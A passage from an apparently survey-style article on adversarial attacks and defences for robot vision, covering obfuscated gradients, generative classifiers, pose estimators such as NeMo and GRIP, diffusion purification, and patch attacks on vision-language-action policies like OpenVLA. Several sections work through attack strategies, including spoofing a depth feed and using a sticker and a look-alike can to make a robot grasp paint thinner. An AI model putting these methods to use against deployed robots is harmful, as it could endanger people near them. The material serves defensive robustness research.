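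The third cause is a long chain of computation, such as an optimisation loop, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching over a different set of variables. For example, if the loop always turns an image into one that a generator could have produced, the attacker can search directly among the generator's outputs, which the loop should leave unchanged.

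Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- a one-step attack works better than a many-step one;
- a black-box attack works better than a white-box one;
- unlimited changes don't always succeed;
- random search finds failures that gradient attacks miss;
- larger changes don't help the attacker.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the absence of these five signs does not prove that a defence is sound, because the signs do not cover every case. Other researchers had begun to treat their absence as proof.

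### Generative classifiers on photographs

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to take the idea beyond digits. Their classifiers also use variational autoencoders but need only ten random samples of $z$ per label instead of thousands. The version that resisted attack best treats $z$ as the common source of the image $x$ and the label $y$:

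$$p(x, y, z) = p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z).$$

A label's score then depends on how well $z$ reconstructs the image, how strongly $z$ predicts the label, and how plausible $z$ is.

Classifiers that modelled the image directly got less than half of CIFAR-10's photographs right even without an attack, so Li and colleagues first tested them on a simpler task, telling aeroplanes from frogs. The best version got 83.9% of images right under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.05 per colour value, about 13 levels out of 255. With changes of up to 0.1, its accuracy fell to 65.6% under one attack and 37.6% under another.

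For all ten classes, Li and colleagues gave the generative classifier features from VGG16, an ordinary pretrained network, instead of the image itself. This raised accuracy on unaltered images to about 90%, and the combined system resisted the attacks they tried much better than VGG16 alone. They also checked whether the attacks had failed because of obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker. They concluded that this was unlikely, because black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones, as they should on a sound defence.

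In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined this system and twelve other defences and weakened all thirteen. They were suspicious of this system's results because its accuracy had stayed above zero on MNIST even when Li and colleagues allowed changes of 0.5 per pixel, enough to turn every digit into the same grey square.

A simple attack that tried thousands of random changes reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. It worked because the classifier's scores were so noisy that it mislabelled the same unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, which meant an attacker could succeed by submitting one image repeatedly.

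Tramèr and colleagues then checked which parts of the score decided the label. Only the part that predicts the label from $z$ mattered. The other parts, including how well the model reconstructed the image, hardly differed between labels. This undermines the main argument for resistance, because the system computed how well each label explained the image but barely used the result to choose one.

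An attack averaged over 100 random samples and aimed only at the deciding part of the system brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The system's detector, meant to reject suspicious images, caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

The most effective attack on the CIFAR-10 version ignored the generative model altogether. It took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a small change that gave the original image the same VGG features:

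$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the part of VGG that computes the features. The attack succeeded every time against the classifier and its detector together. As with the detergent that iCub labelled as a cup, $\Phi$ produced nearly the same features for the attacked image as for a normal image of the wrong class, so no later check could tell the two images apart.

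These attacks don't show how robust ABS is. ABS has no feature network in front of its generative model, and its score depends directly on the reconstruction. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on it.

Current diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are much better at modelling photographs than the autoencoders of 2018. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, has the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. A reliable answer takes many random draws of noise, so a proper attack has to average over them too. Tests therefore take a lot of compute, which makes it easier to settle for a weak attack that can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation which found that earlier tests had overestimated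 the robustness gained from using diffusion models to clean images.

Diffusion models can also help an ordinary classifier. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training. The paper uses diffusion models to supply extra training images and shape the classifier's features, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that a classifier using a diffusion model's internal features achieved good robustness without adversarial training. Neither approach chooses the label that best explains the image, so these results are not evidence for generative classification.

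### Rendering learned features instead of depths

Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), at Johns Hopkins University, developed *NeMo* (short for "neural mesh models"), a method related to GRIP's for ordinary colour images. Comparing rendered and real colours works badly because paint and lighting vary and a slightly wrong pose can fit better than the poses close to it, so NeMo compares features computed by a network.

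Each point on NeMo's 3D model of, say, a car stores the features that the network usually computes for that part of a car. Training makes these features differ from one part of the car to another and from the background. For a new image, NeMo computes a map of features $F$, tries 144 starting poses, and improves the best one with gradient steps. Apart from constants, the error it reduces for the parts of the image covered by the object is

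$$\sum_{i} \lVert f_i - \theta_{r(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the measured feature at position $i$ and $\theta_{r(i)}$ the stored feature of the model point that the pose places there. To cope with occlusion, NeMo may treat any position as background if that fits better, so a pedestrian in front of a car doesn't ruin the match.

The table gives the percentage of images in which the estimated rotation was within 30° or 10° of the true rotation. The images show 12 kinds of object, partly covered by pasted pictures of other things. The NeMo results are for its best version, which uses simple boxes as 3D models.

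| Method | Limit | No occlusion | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo with boxes | 30° | 86.7 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary network, one per object type | 30° | 87.6 | 73.2 | 58.4 | 43.1 |
| StarMap, based on keypoints | 30° | 89.4 | 71.1 | 47.2 | 22.9 |
| NeMo with boxes | 10° | 63.2 | 49.9 | 34.5 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary network, one per object type | 10° | 43.9 | 28.1 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
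| StarMap, based on keypoints | 10° | 59.5 | 34.4 | 13.9 | 3.7 |

NeMo handles occlusion much better than StarMap. Its lead over the ordinary network is modest at an error threshold of 30° and larger at 10°. All the methods received the object's true centre and size, so the test covers rotation only. NeMo takes about 8 seconds per image.

*Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes NTDM, a later system from the same group that lets the 3D model change shape and also classifies the object. NTDM fits a model of each class to the image and chooses the class with the smallest error, which makes it a generative classifier in the same sense as ABS. It labelled 94.1% of unoccluded images correctly, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary network. With 40–60% of the object hidden, NTDM scored 67.8% and the ordinary network 74.1%. NTDM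 matched the ordinary network only under the heaviest occlusion, with 43.2% against 42.6%.

The main experiments with NeMo and NTDM cover occlusion, unfamiliar viewpoints, and changes in shape, texture and weather, but not optimised perturbations. FoundationPose is another estimator that renders an object and compares it with the image, and the tests of it described earlier also concern lighting and occlusion.

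NeMo's success with occlusion may not carry over to attacks. A pasted picture spoils the features where it lies, and NeMo can treat that part as background. An optimised perturbation can change features all over the image and make some of them match the wrong part of the object. Because NeMo's feature network is conventional, an attacker could adapt the attack on VGG features by taking an image of the same car from behind and searching for a small change to the original image that reproduces the rear view's features. If this succeeded, NeMo would fit the wrong pose with a small error.

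This is more worrying because NeMo did better with a plain box than with a detailed 3D model of a car, which means that most of the information is in the features rather than the shape. A check against measured depth, as in GRIP, at least uses data that the colour network didn't produce.

### What an attacker could do to GRIP

Chen and colleagues tested no attacks, so the rest of this section is analysis based on GRIP's published rules and the invented example used earlier. In that example, the can's true pose scored 0.84 and a false pose at a bleach bottle scored 0.31.

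GRIP would probably look very robust to a standard gradient attack, but that result would be misleading because GRIP has all three causes of obfuscated gradients: its count of matching points has no useful gradient, its samples are random, and its search can take hundreds of rounds. An adaptive attacker could replace the count with a smooth function of the depth difference, average over several runs, or attack only the detector.

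**Corrupted depth.** The ABS bound has a rough counterpart here. Suppose an attacker can change the depth at a share $f$ of the points that count towards each of the four matching terms, both at the can and at the bleach. These terms have a combined weight of 0.9, so the true score can fall by at most $0.9f$ and the false score can rise by at most $0.9f$. To close the gap of 0.53, the attacker needs

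$$f \ge \frac{0.53}{2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.29,$$

or nearly a third of the points on both objects. That supports the case for generative inference, since a few altered pixels would not be enough.

The edges are an easier target because edge points carry a quarter of the total weight, although there are far fewer of them than surface points. If an attacker spoiled every edge match at the can and faked every one at the bleach, the true pose's score would fall by 0.225 and the false pose's would rise by 0.2. The true pose's lead would shrink from 0.53 to about 0.1.

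An attacker with access to the depth feed doesn't need to optimise anything, because the graphics software that GRIP uses to predict a can's depth could also render a fake can. For a can 6 cm wide and 12 cm tall, 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, the attacker would overwrite about 2,600 depth values, less than 1% of a 640 × 480 image. The fake would match GRIP's prediction almost perfectly. The attacker could also make the real can appear 5 cm closer. GRIP's estimated pose would move with it and still score well, since the score doesn't check whether the can is standing on the table. The error would exceed the 4 cm that GRIP's robot can tolerate.

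Faking an object is much harder without access to the feed. The scratched lens cover described earlier caused huge depth errors, but they formed a streak rather than the shape of a can. A streak across the real can would lower the true pose's score and might stop the robot from finding it. Random depth noise would do the same. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1 cm, only about 38% of points would still match at the true pose. Either attack could prevent a grasp, but a robot that doesn't act on low scores would at least not pick up the wrong thing.

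**Misleading proposals.** A printed patch could attack the colour-based detector without affecting the depth data. It would have little effect on the final score but could do more harm at the start of the search. In the earlier example, there was a 4% chance that none of the 625 samples would start in the real can's box. If a patch created enough false boxes to raise the detector's total score for "can" from 20 to 200, that chance would rise to 73%.

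GRIP's random jumps might still bring a sample to the can, but samples that drift onto the bare table score badly and tend to disappear. A can far from the patch and other objects would therefore be hard to reach. Spreading some samples evenly over the table in every round would make this attack less effective, but would also slow the search.

U6DA transfers poorly to networks that use depth, but this is little evidence about this attack, because those networks don't select regions by drawing samples from a detector's boxes.

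**Objects of similar shape.** Suppose the attacker puts paint thinner next to the drink, in a can of the same size, and adds a patch that makes the detector 90% confident that it is the drink. The detector is only 10% confident in the real drink. Both cans match the depth data equally well, so their scores differ only because of the detector's confidence: 0.92 for the paint thinner and 0.84 for the drink. GRIP stops searching as soon as a score reaches 0.9, so it would accept the paint thinner. GRIP is therefore no harder to attack here than the detector alone.

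This attack needs only an ordinary object and a sticker. For objects that don't exist in a convenient size, an attacker could 3D-print a shell, as AdvGrasp did to make its deformed soup can. Comparing the printed label as well as the shape would help, but would also give the attacker a second image-based score to target.

An attacker may not need a perturbation to redirect the robot. GRIP returns only its best pose for each object, so adding an identical can in full view and partly hiding the original would usually be enough. The robot would then reach for the added can, which could be at the edge of the table or next to somebody's hand. A threshold on the score can't prevent this, because the label and the pose would both be correct. Keeping every pose that scores well would at least reveal that there are two cans and let the robot ask which one to take.

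## Can a generative model clean the camera image before the robot uses it?

Purification changes a suspect image to remove a perturbation before the robot's network processes it. Like GRIP, it leaves that network unchanged, but it needs no 3D models of the objects. The best-known method, DiffPure, lost nearly all its accuracy once researchers attacked the purifier itself, and there seems to be no published test of it on a robot. Methods that repair only part of the image have done better in simulation. The best of them raised a robot's success rate to about 53% under an attack that otherwise made every attempt fail.

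### Adding noise and removing it again

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned a diffusion model's ability to remove noise into a defence, DiffPure, which has two steps. It first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with noise:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ holds a random number for each colour value, and $t^*$ sets the amount of noise. At $t^* = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $t^* = 1$ almost nothing of it remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

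The noise is meant to hide the perturbation, and the model is then meant to fill in ordinary content because it was trained only on ordinary pictures. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10 they mostly used $t^* = 0.1$, which with the usual noise schedule gives noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255, five times the permitted change of 8 levels.

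The noise hides the perturbation in each individual pixel, but not in the image as a whole. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. In a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, random noise of 41 levels typically shifts the score by 41 × √3,072, or about 2,270 times the weight. A change of 8 levels aligned with the weights shifts it by about 23,000 times the weight, even after the mixing step has shrunk the change slightly. Whether the perturbation disappears therefore depends on how the diffusion model responds to it, and an attacker can influence that response.

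### What the robot loses in detail

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much removes the content of the picture, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains. In one test by Nie and colleagues, raising the noise level $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy under attack from 77.43% to 81.40% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.03% to 89.02%. With still more noise, accuracy under attack fell too. The best noise level was higher for attacks that slightly bend the image than for attacks that change colour values.

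Purification probably harms a robot's performance more than these figures indicate. A classifier can still recognise a mug whose handle has shifted slightly in the purified image, but a gripper needs the handle's correct position. With a focal length of 600 pixels, 1 cm on an object 1 m away covers 6 pixels of a 640-pixel-wide image. If the software shrinks the image to a width of 224 pixels, as many image models require, 1 cm covers only about 2 pixels. At that size, a purifier that redrew the handle 2 pixels to the left would move the grasp by about a centimetre.

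The risk exists even without an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers on clean images and found that diffusion-based ones made stronger structured changes than blurring or JPEG compression. Nobody seems to have measured how far such changes move an estimated pose. A system like GRIP could limit the damage by using the purified image only to propose bounding boxes and taking the pose from the original depth data.

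Adversarial patches are a bigger problem because DiffPure relies on the perturbation being small. A patch can change a colour value by 200 levels, and noise of 41 levels leaves it plainly visible. Enough noise to hide the patch would also hide the scissors next to it. Nie and colleagues add that the method is too slow for real-time tasks and can't defend against colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

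### Attacks aimed at the purifier

In its first results, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8 levels, while the best comparable adversarially trained network kept 65.24%. It also coped with three different kinds of attack, keeping 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% accuracy. A network adversarially trained on only the first kind kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

But DiffPure is random and uses a long chain of computation, both of which can cause obfuscated gradients. Computing exact gradients through the whole chain also takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used an approximate method. *DiffAttack* (2023) was an early attempt to overcome these obstacles with an attack designed for diffusion purifiers.

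*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found errors in how all previous attacks had computed their gradients. In one case, rounding caused the diffusion model to run at slightly different time steps during the gradient calculation than during purification. With the errors corrected, a standard attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% under an earlier attack.

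Earlier tests had also purified each attacked image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the image. If each purification independently fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten fails is 65%. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications failed, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.19%. Taking a majority vote of the ten results raised it to 39.45%.

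A robot's camera takes many pictures of the same table, so a printed patch has many chances to work. One success could mislead a system that plans a whole grasp from one image, but a VLA policy may recover.

Voting did not help against a second attack by Kassis and colleagues, which changes neighbouring pixels together. Noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels over a small area, while a smooth change remains. Even with voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to zero with three ImageNet classifiers and to about 3% with two CIFAR-10 classifiers. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this attack limits the change to the image by a perceptual measure instead of limiting the change to each colour value. An adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did no better, with an accuracy of 0.78%.

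Kassis and colleagues argue that such attacks steer the diffusion model, itself a neural network with exploitable errors, into generating an image that the classifier gets wrong. Other evidence suggests that DiffPure never removed perturbations very well. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random numbers and concluded that these purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purification mostly smooths or redirects a perturbation and seldom restores the original image.

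### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent figures come from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. Their purifier improves the image gradually. In each round it adds a lot of noise to one copy of the image and a little to another, and denoises both. The first result, $u_c$, keeps the coarse structure but loses detail. The second, $u_f$, keeps the detail but perhaps also some of the perturbation. TARO then moves the image towards

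$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much detail returns. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an attack that can change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The same classifier without a purifier gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones.

| $\gamma$ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.28 | 73.56 |
| 1.0 | 91.46 | 85.93 |
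| 1.5 | 93.09 | 87.04 |
| 3.0 | 91.46 | 55.79 |

With too little detail, accuracy drops on both kinds of image. With too much, it drops mainly under attack.

Wesego and Rooshenas also used the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. A version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%, while TARO kept 90.10%. This version of TARO includes a second model that learned what perturbations look like from example attacks, so it depends more on the type of attack than purification normally does. The test covered only 64 images, so the uncertainty is about 7 percentage points either way.

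The attack in the table used a shortcut to compute its gradients, and Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks with the wrong gradients can make purifiers of this type look far more robust than they are. When they ran a different attack through the full computation, on 128 images, accuracy was 71.09% for plain TARO and 87.50% for the version with the second model.

An earlier purifier, MimicDiffusion, had this problem. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked one only as a guide. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy under attack, but the gradients used in that attack didn't pass through the guidance. After correcting this, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% accuracy when a single failed purification counted as a failure, and 25.78% when the label was chosen by a vote across purifications. TARO's developers attacked their own method much more carefully, but I would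 still want to see someone else attack it.

Record results on larger photographs call for similar care. *NADD* (2026) reports the highest accuracy yet on ImageNet, both with and without AutoAttack, but several studies cited in *AMRM-Pure* (2026) found that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Stronger attacks take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier's worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 14.1% under a small attack, but the attack could process only 16 images a day on each data-centre processor.

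A few groups have tested purification on models that combine images with language, which are closer to VLA policies than classifiers are. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) reports that DiffPure raised one such model's score on questions about attacked images from 28.88 to 61.64. The purifier in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise only until the image's meaning, as measured by an encoder, stops changing. It withstood adaptive attacks by its developers, but they attribute this partly to how long a full attack would take to compute. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

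### Repairing only part of the image

If the attack is a patch, the purifier can leave the rest of the scene alone. Let $B$ be a mask that is 1 inside the suspicious region and 0 elsewhere, and let $u$ be some repair. The robot then receives

$$\tilde I = (1-B)\odot I + B\odot u(I),$$

where $I$ is the camera image and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The can and the gripper stay exactly where they were, as long as the mask doesn't cover them. The hard part is finding the patch.

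*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) describes several earlier methods. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model both to find the patch and to restore what it covers, after tuning the text prompt on a few examples. PAD looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings and that compress differently, refines their outlines with a segmentation network, and paints them black. APEX finds the patch from its blur and borders and fills the gap with LaMa, a network trained to complete pictures. The developers of these three methods tested how well they located patches and helped recognition models, but not whether a robot could still act on the repaired image.

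Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) worked with robots in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*. Their method, BYOVLA, uses a vision-language model and a segmentation model to find the image regions that don't matter for the task. It then disturbs each region slightly and measures how much the policy's action changes. BYOVLA paints out irrelevant objects that the policy is sensitive to and recolours distracting backgrounds.

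On real robots, distracting objects and backgrounds reduced success by up to 40%, and BYOVLA recovered nearly all of the loss. These distractions were not optimised against the policy. BYOVLA might still help against an attack like the textured mustard bottle of Lee and colleagues, since the bottle is irrelevant to fetching a soup can. It would be less useful against a patch stuck to the can, because it has to leave the can unaltered. Painting the bottle out of the image also creates a new danger, because the bottle is still on the table and the arm can hit it.

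### Choosing repairs by the policy's attention

RECLAIM, a method by Zhu and colleagues, uses the VLA policy itself to find the patch and choose a repair. It needs no retraining or second model.

RECLAIM starts with a map of how strongly the policy's image encoder attends to each part of the image. Both a patch and the robot's arm tend to attract steady attention, so RECLAIM uses the joint angles and the camera's position to compute where the arm should appear, and discounts the attention there. It then flags up to five of the remaining hotspots as possible patches.

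RECLAIM then tries nine edits on each suspect region and runs the policy on each edited image. The edits are various kinds of greying, blurring, averaging and median filtering, plus Telea inpainting, a 2004 algorithm that extends the surrounding colours inwards. None of the nine uses a learned generative model. If $m_0$ is the share of attention on the region before an edit and $m$ the share afterwards, the edit's score is essentially

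$$J = \frac{m_0 - m}{m_0} + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s + |\Delta H|}.$$

$\Delta H$ is the reduction in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and $s$ is a constant set from ordinary images. If an edit cuts the attention on a region from 30% to 6%, the first term is 0.8. RECLAIM accepts an edit only if a different type of edit leaves the attention elsewhere in the image about the same, which guards against edits that merely damage the image. If no edit qualifies, RECLAIM leaves the image unchanged. It normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 control steps, but stops using it if the arm moves into the region.

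Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA in simulation, pasting Wang and colleagues' action-pushing patch over the background at 50 × 50 pixels. The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts in the four LIBERO suites. The PAD results come from a version of PAD that Zhu and colleagues made faster without changing its output.

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
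| No patch, no defence | 85.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 | 50.00 | 68.75 |
| No patch, RECLAIM | 85.00 | 85.00 | 70.00 | 30.00 | 67.50 |
| Patch, no defence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Patch, PAD | 26.67 | 61.67 | 56.67 | 18.33 | 40.83 |
| Patch, APEX | – | 41.67 | 53.33 | – | – |
| Patch, RECLAIM with Telea inpainting only | 38.33 | 71.67 | 46.67 | 35.00 | 47.92 |
| Patch, RECLAIM | 38.33 | 70.00 | 65.00 | 38.33 | 52.92 |

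RECLAIM restored about three-quarters of the success rate lost to the attack. With the same settings, it raised the success rate to 53.75% against the EDPA patch and 54.58% against a patch designed to transfer between policies. It did worst, at 38.33%, against another patch by Wang and colleagues, which disrupts the direction of movement. Without the defence, the success rate under these three attacks was at most 8.75%.

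APEX is the only method in the comparison that repairs the image with a learned generative model, LaMa. On the two suites where Zhu and colleagues tested it, it did worse than PAD, which paints the suspected patch black. This is weak evidence against generative repair, because APEX's masks also matched the patches less closely than PAD's. Finding the patch seems to matter more than filling the gap realistically. A version of RECLAIM that greyed out every suspect region succeeded in only 7.08% of rollouts.

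The success rate also fell, to 4.17%, when RECLAIM chose its edits again at every step. Its masks were much less accurate in that test, which may explain most of the drop. But a constantly changing image may also disturb a policy, and diffusion purification with new random noise for every frame would have the same problem.

When there was no attack, RECLAIM did almost no harm on average, but success on long tasks fell from 10 of 20 rollouts to 6 of 20. That drop could be chance, but this is less likely because RECLAIM also reduced success on long tasks in tests with harmless patches. Success fell from 32 to 17 of 60 rollouts with a plain grey square, and from 26 to 11 with a scrambled version of the attack pattern. RECLAIM also did little for a second policy, NORA, whose success under attack rose only from 37.08% to 40.12%.

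The biggest gap is that Zhu and colleagues made all their patches in advance and report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about RECLAIM could optimise a patch to attract less attention, or place it where the arm often passes, because RECLAIM discounts attention there. The score also favours edits that make the policy more certain, but a policy can be certain of a wrong action. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* went further by testing an attack that took its detection rule into account, as well as the attack that had to preserve the robot's image features, but it ran both only on the Spatial suite.

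### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Diffusion purification assumes that an attacked image is unlikely under a model of ordinary images. PAD and similar methods assume the same about the patch. Two attacks from 2026 use diffusion models to make more natural-looking patterns.

The first is DURA, from *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It takes an ordinary picture, adds noise, and denoises it in 200 steps. After each step, it changes the picture slightly to make the robot more likely to perform an action chosen by the attacker, such as standing still. It also pulls the picture back towards the version that denoising alone would have produced. A black-box attacker can estimate which changes to make by trying random variations and observing the robot's actions, but this takes about 200,000 queries per patch.

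With full access to OpenVLA, DURA made every simulated rollout fail. The black-box version made 86.0% fail. With the unmodified picture, 39.5% failed, compared with 23.5% with no patch. In a physical demonstration, a robot arm putting a slice of bread in a basket froze when the printed patch came into view and resumed when it was gone, but there are no success rates for the real robot.

*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates textures for everyday things such as tablecloths. It searches for starting noise from which an unmodified diffusion model produces a harmful texture, and tests the candidates in simulated rollouts. The search needs the policy's attention maps but not its gradients. Across two policies, the textures caused failures in 57.9% of the tasks that the robot completed with a plain colour in the same place, compared with 19.7% for random natural textures and 44.7%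 for the best earlier patch.

Xia and colleagues also measured how suspicious the scenes looked, using an anomaly detector set to flag about 5% of clean scenes. It flagged 45% of scenes with their textures and 97.5% to 100% of those with conventional patches. Their textures are therefore harder to detect than conventional patches, but the detector still flagged them about nine times as often as clean scenes. Some of this increase may come from adding any new texture, since they don't report how often the detector flagged random natural ones. In a separate comparison with a large collection of photographs, their textures were at a distance of 0.385 from ordinary images, compared with 0.594 to 0.680 for conventional patches and 0.159 for random natural textures.

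Neither paper reports a test against diffusion purification, DIFFender, PAD or RECLAIM, and there seems to be no such test elsewhere. DURA was tested only against JPEG compression, coarser colours and added noise. With the strongest compression, 90% of OpenVLA rollouts still failed. These are weak defences anyway. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on attacked web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did.

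DURA resists compression and noise, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on the fine pixel detail that a purifier using a moderate amount of noise removes best. A diffusion model would also be less likely to change a picture that a similar model produced. Adding more noise might still defeat the attack by turning the patch into a different, harmless picture, but it would also change the objects that the robot has to grasp.

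The assumption about appearance is therefore weaker than it was, though the detector results show that it still has some value. RECLAIM depends on it less than DIFFender or PAD do, because it looks for regions that attract the policy's attention, regardless of appearance. A natural-looking tablecloth could still be a problem for RECLAIM if it fills much of the image, since RECLAIM would have to edit the background behind every object on the table.

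## Can a defence act before the error becomes hard to undo?

An earlier attack no longer affects a classifier's answer once it receives a clean image, but a robot that has spent two seconds reaching for the wrong place is still there, and it may have knocked over a can on the way. In one simulated test, a robot could still finish only about a third of its tasks after two seconds under an optimised patch. Most defences with published timings take longer than that to run one full check. The delay matters mainly if the robot keeps moving during the check.

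### What remains after the patch has gone

The two-second figure comes from *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used EDPA patches to attack OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Long and Goal suites. This policy outputs movements in action chunks of eight, each lasting 0.4 seconds at 20 movements per second. Wu and colleagues removed the patch at the end of a chunk and let the same policy continue with clean images up to the task's step limit. They counted time from the attack's onset, when the patch began to change the policy's actions more than a random patch normally does.

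The comparison requires restarting the simulator from exactly the same moment, but LIBERO's standard snapshot was incomplete. It omitted, for example, the gripper controller's internal command and some settings that determine where fixtures stand. Some pixels in a restored scene could differ from the original by up to 198 levels out of 255, even though the saved physics was identical. Wu and colleagues also saved the missing values, and used a restart only if it reproduced the original actions and outcome exactly.

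They also needed to rule out simpler explanations. The patch might have hidden something important, or any errors of that size might be hard to recover from. One control was a random patch in the same place. For two others, they left the image alone and added errors to the robot's actions. If $a$ is the action that the policy predicts from a clean image, $a^\delta$ its prediction with the patch, and $D$ the number of values in an action, the average error is

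$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\lVert a^\delta - a\rVert_1 .$$

They then picked a random direction $u$ and scaled it to the same average size:

$$\eta = \rho\,\frac{u}{\tfrac{1}{D}\lVert u\rVert_1}.$$

In one version, the direction changed with every chunk. In the other, it stayed the same for the whole episode, because errors in a constant direction might take the arm further off course than errors that partly cancel.

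The table gives the percentage of LIBERO-Long episodes that the robot finished after the patch or the added errors stopped. Without any disturbance, it finished all of them.

| Chunks since onset | Optimised patch | Random patch | Errors in changing directions | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 92.2 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
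| 5 | 36.2 | 95.7 | 89.9 | 87.0 |

On the Goal suite, 39.3% of attacked episodes were recoverable after five chunks, compared with 85.4% to 93.3% for the controls. Occlusion, error size and a steady direction therefore explain only a small part of the loss. Wu and colleagues don't identify what causes the rest. One plausible explanation is that the patch pushes the arm in directions that matter for the task more often than random directions do.

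The original OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time, did even worse, recovering in 3.0% of episodes after the same two seconds, against 42.4% with a random patch. But the two policies share most of their design, and Wu and colleagues tested only one type of attack. They also pasted the patch digitally at a fixed position in both camera images, so a printed patch might do less harm.

### Is the damage permanent?

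"Unrecoverable" here means that the robot ran out of steps. No object left the workspace in any run. On the Goal suite, the arm hardly touched anything during the attack, so the main problem afterwards was the arm's bad position. The attack typically began at step 10, and five chunks take 40 steps. Under the 300-step limit that Zhu and colleagues used for this suite, the robot would still have had about 12 seconds left.

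The policy probably failed because it had learned from demonstrations that rarely or never passed through such positions. If so, a simple controller might help. The robot's joint sensors record where the arm was before the attack, so the controller could move it back there and let the policy start again. Wu and colleagues didn't test this. It would be less reliable on the Long suite, where the attacked arm was in contact with the scene for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 0.5 without an attack. It also wouldn't help with a can that had already fallen over.

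A patch can do harm even if it is in view only some of the time. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy π0.5 on LIBERO's longest tasks with a patch that appeared only 3 or 10 times per rollout. Success fell from 54.4% without a patch to 46.8% with 3 appearances and 26.0% with 10. The paper's defence checks the policy's internal activity for signs of the patch and, if it finds them, weakens one internal feature that tends to accompany patches. This raised success only to 49.2% and 32.4%. Perfect detection gave 52.2% and 29.2%, so slow or missed detection wasn't the main problem, and weakening the feature apparently doesn't restore the correct action.

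### Switching on a defence late

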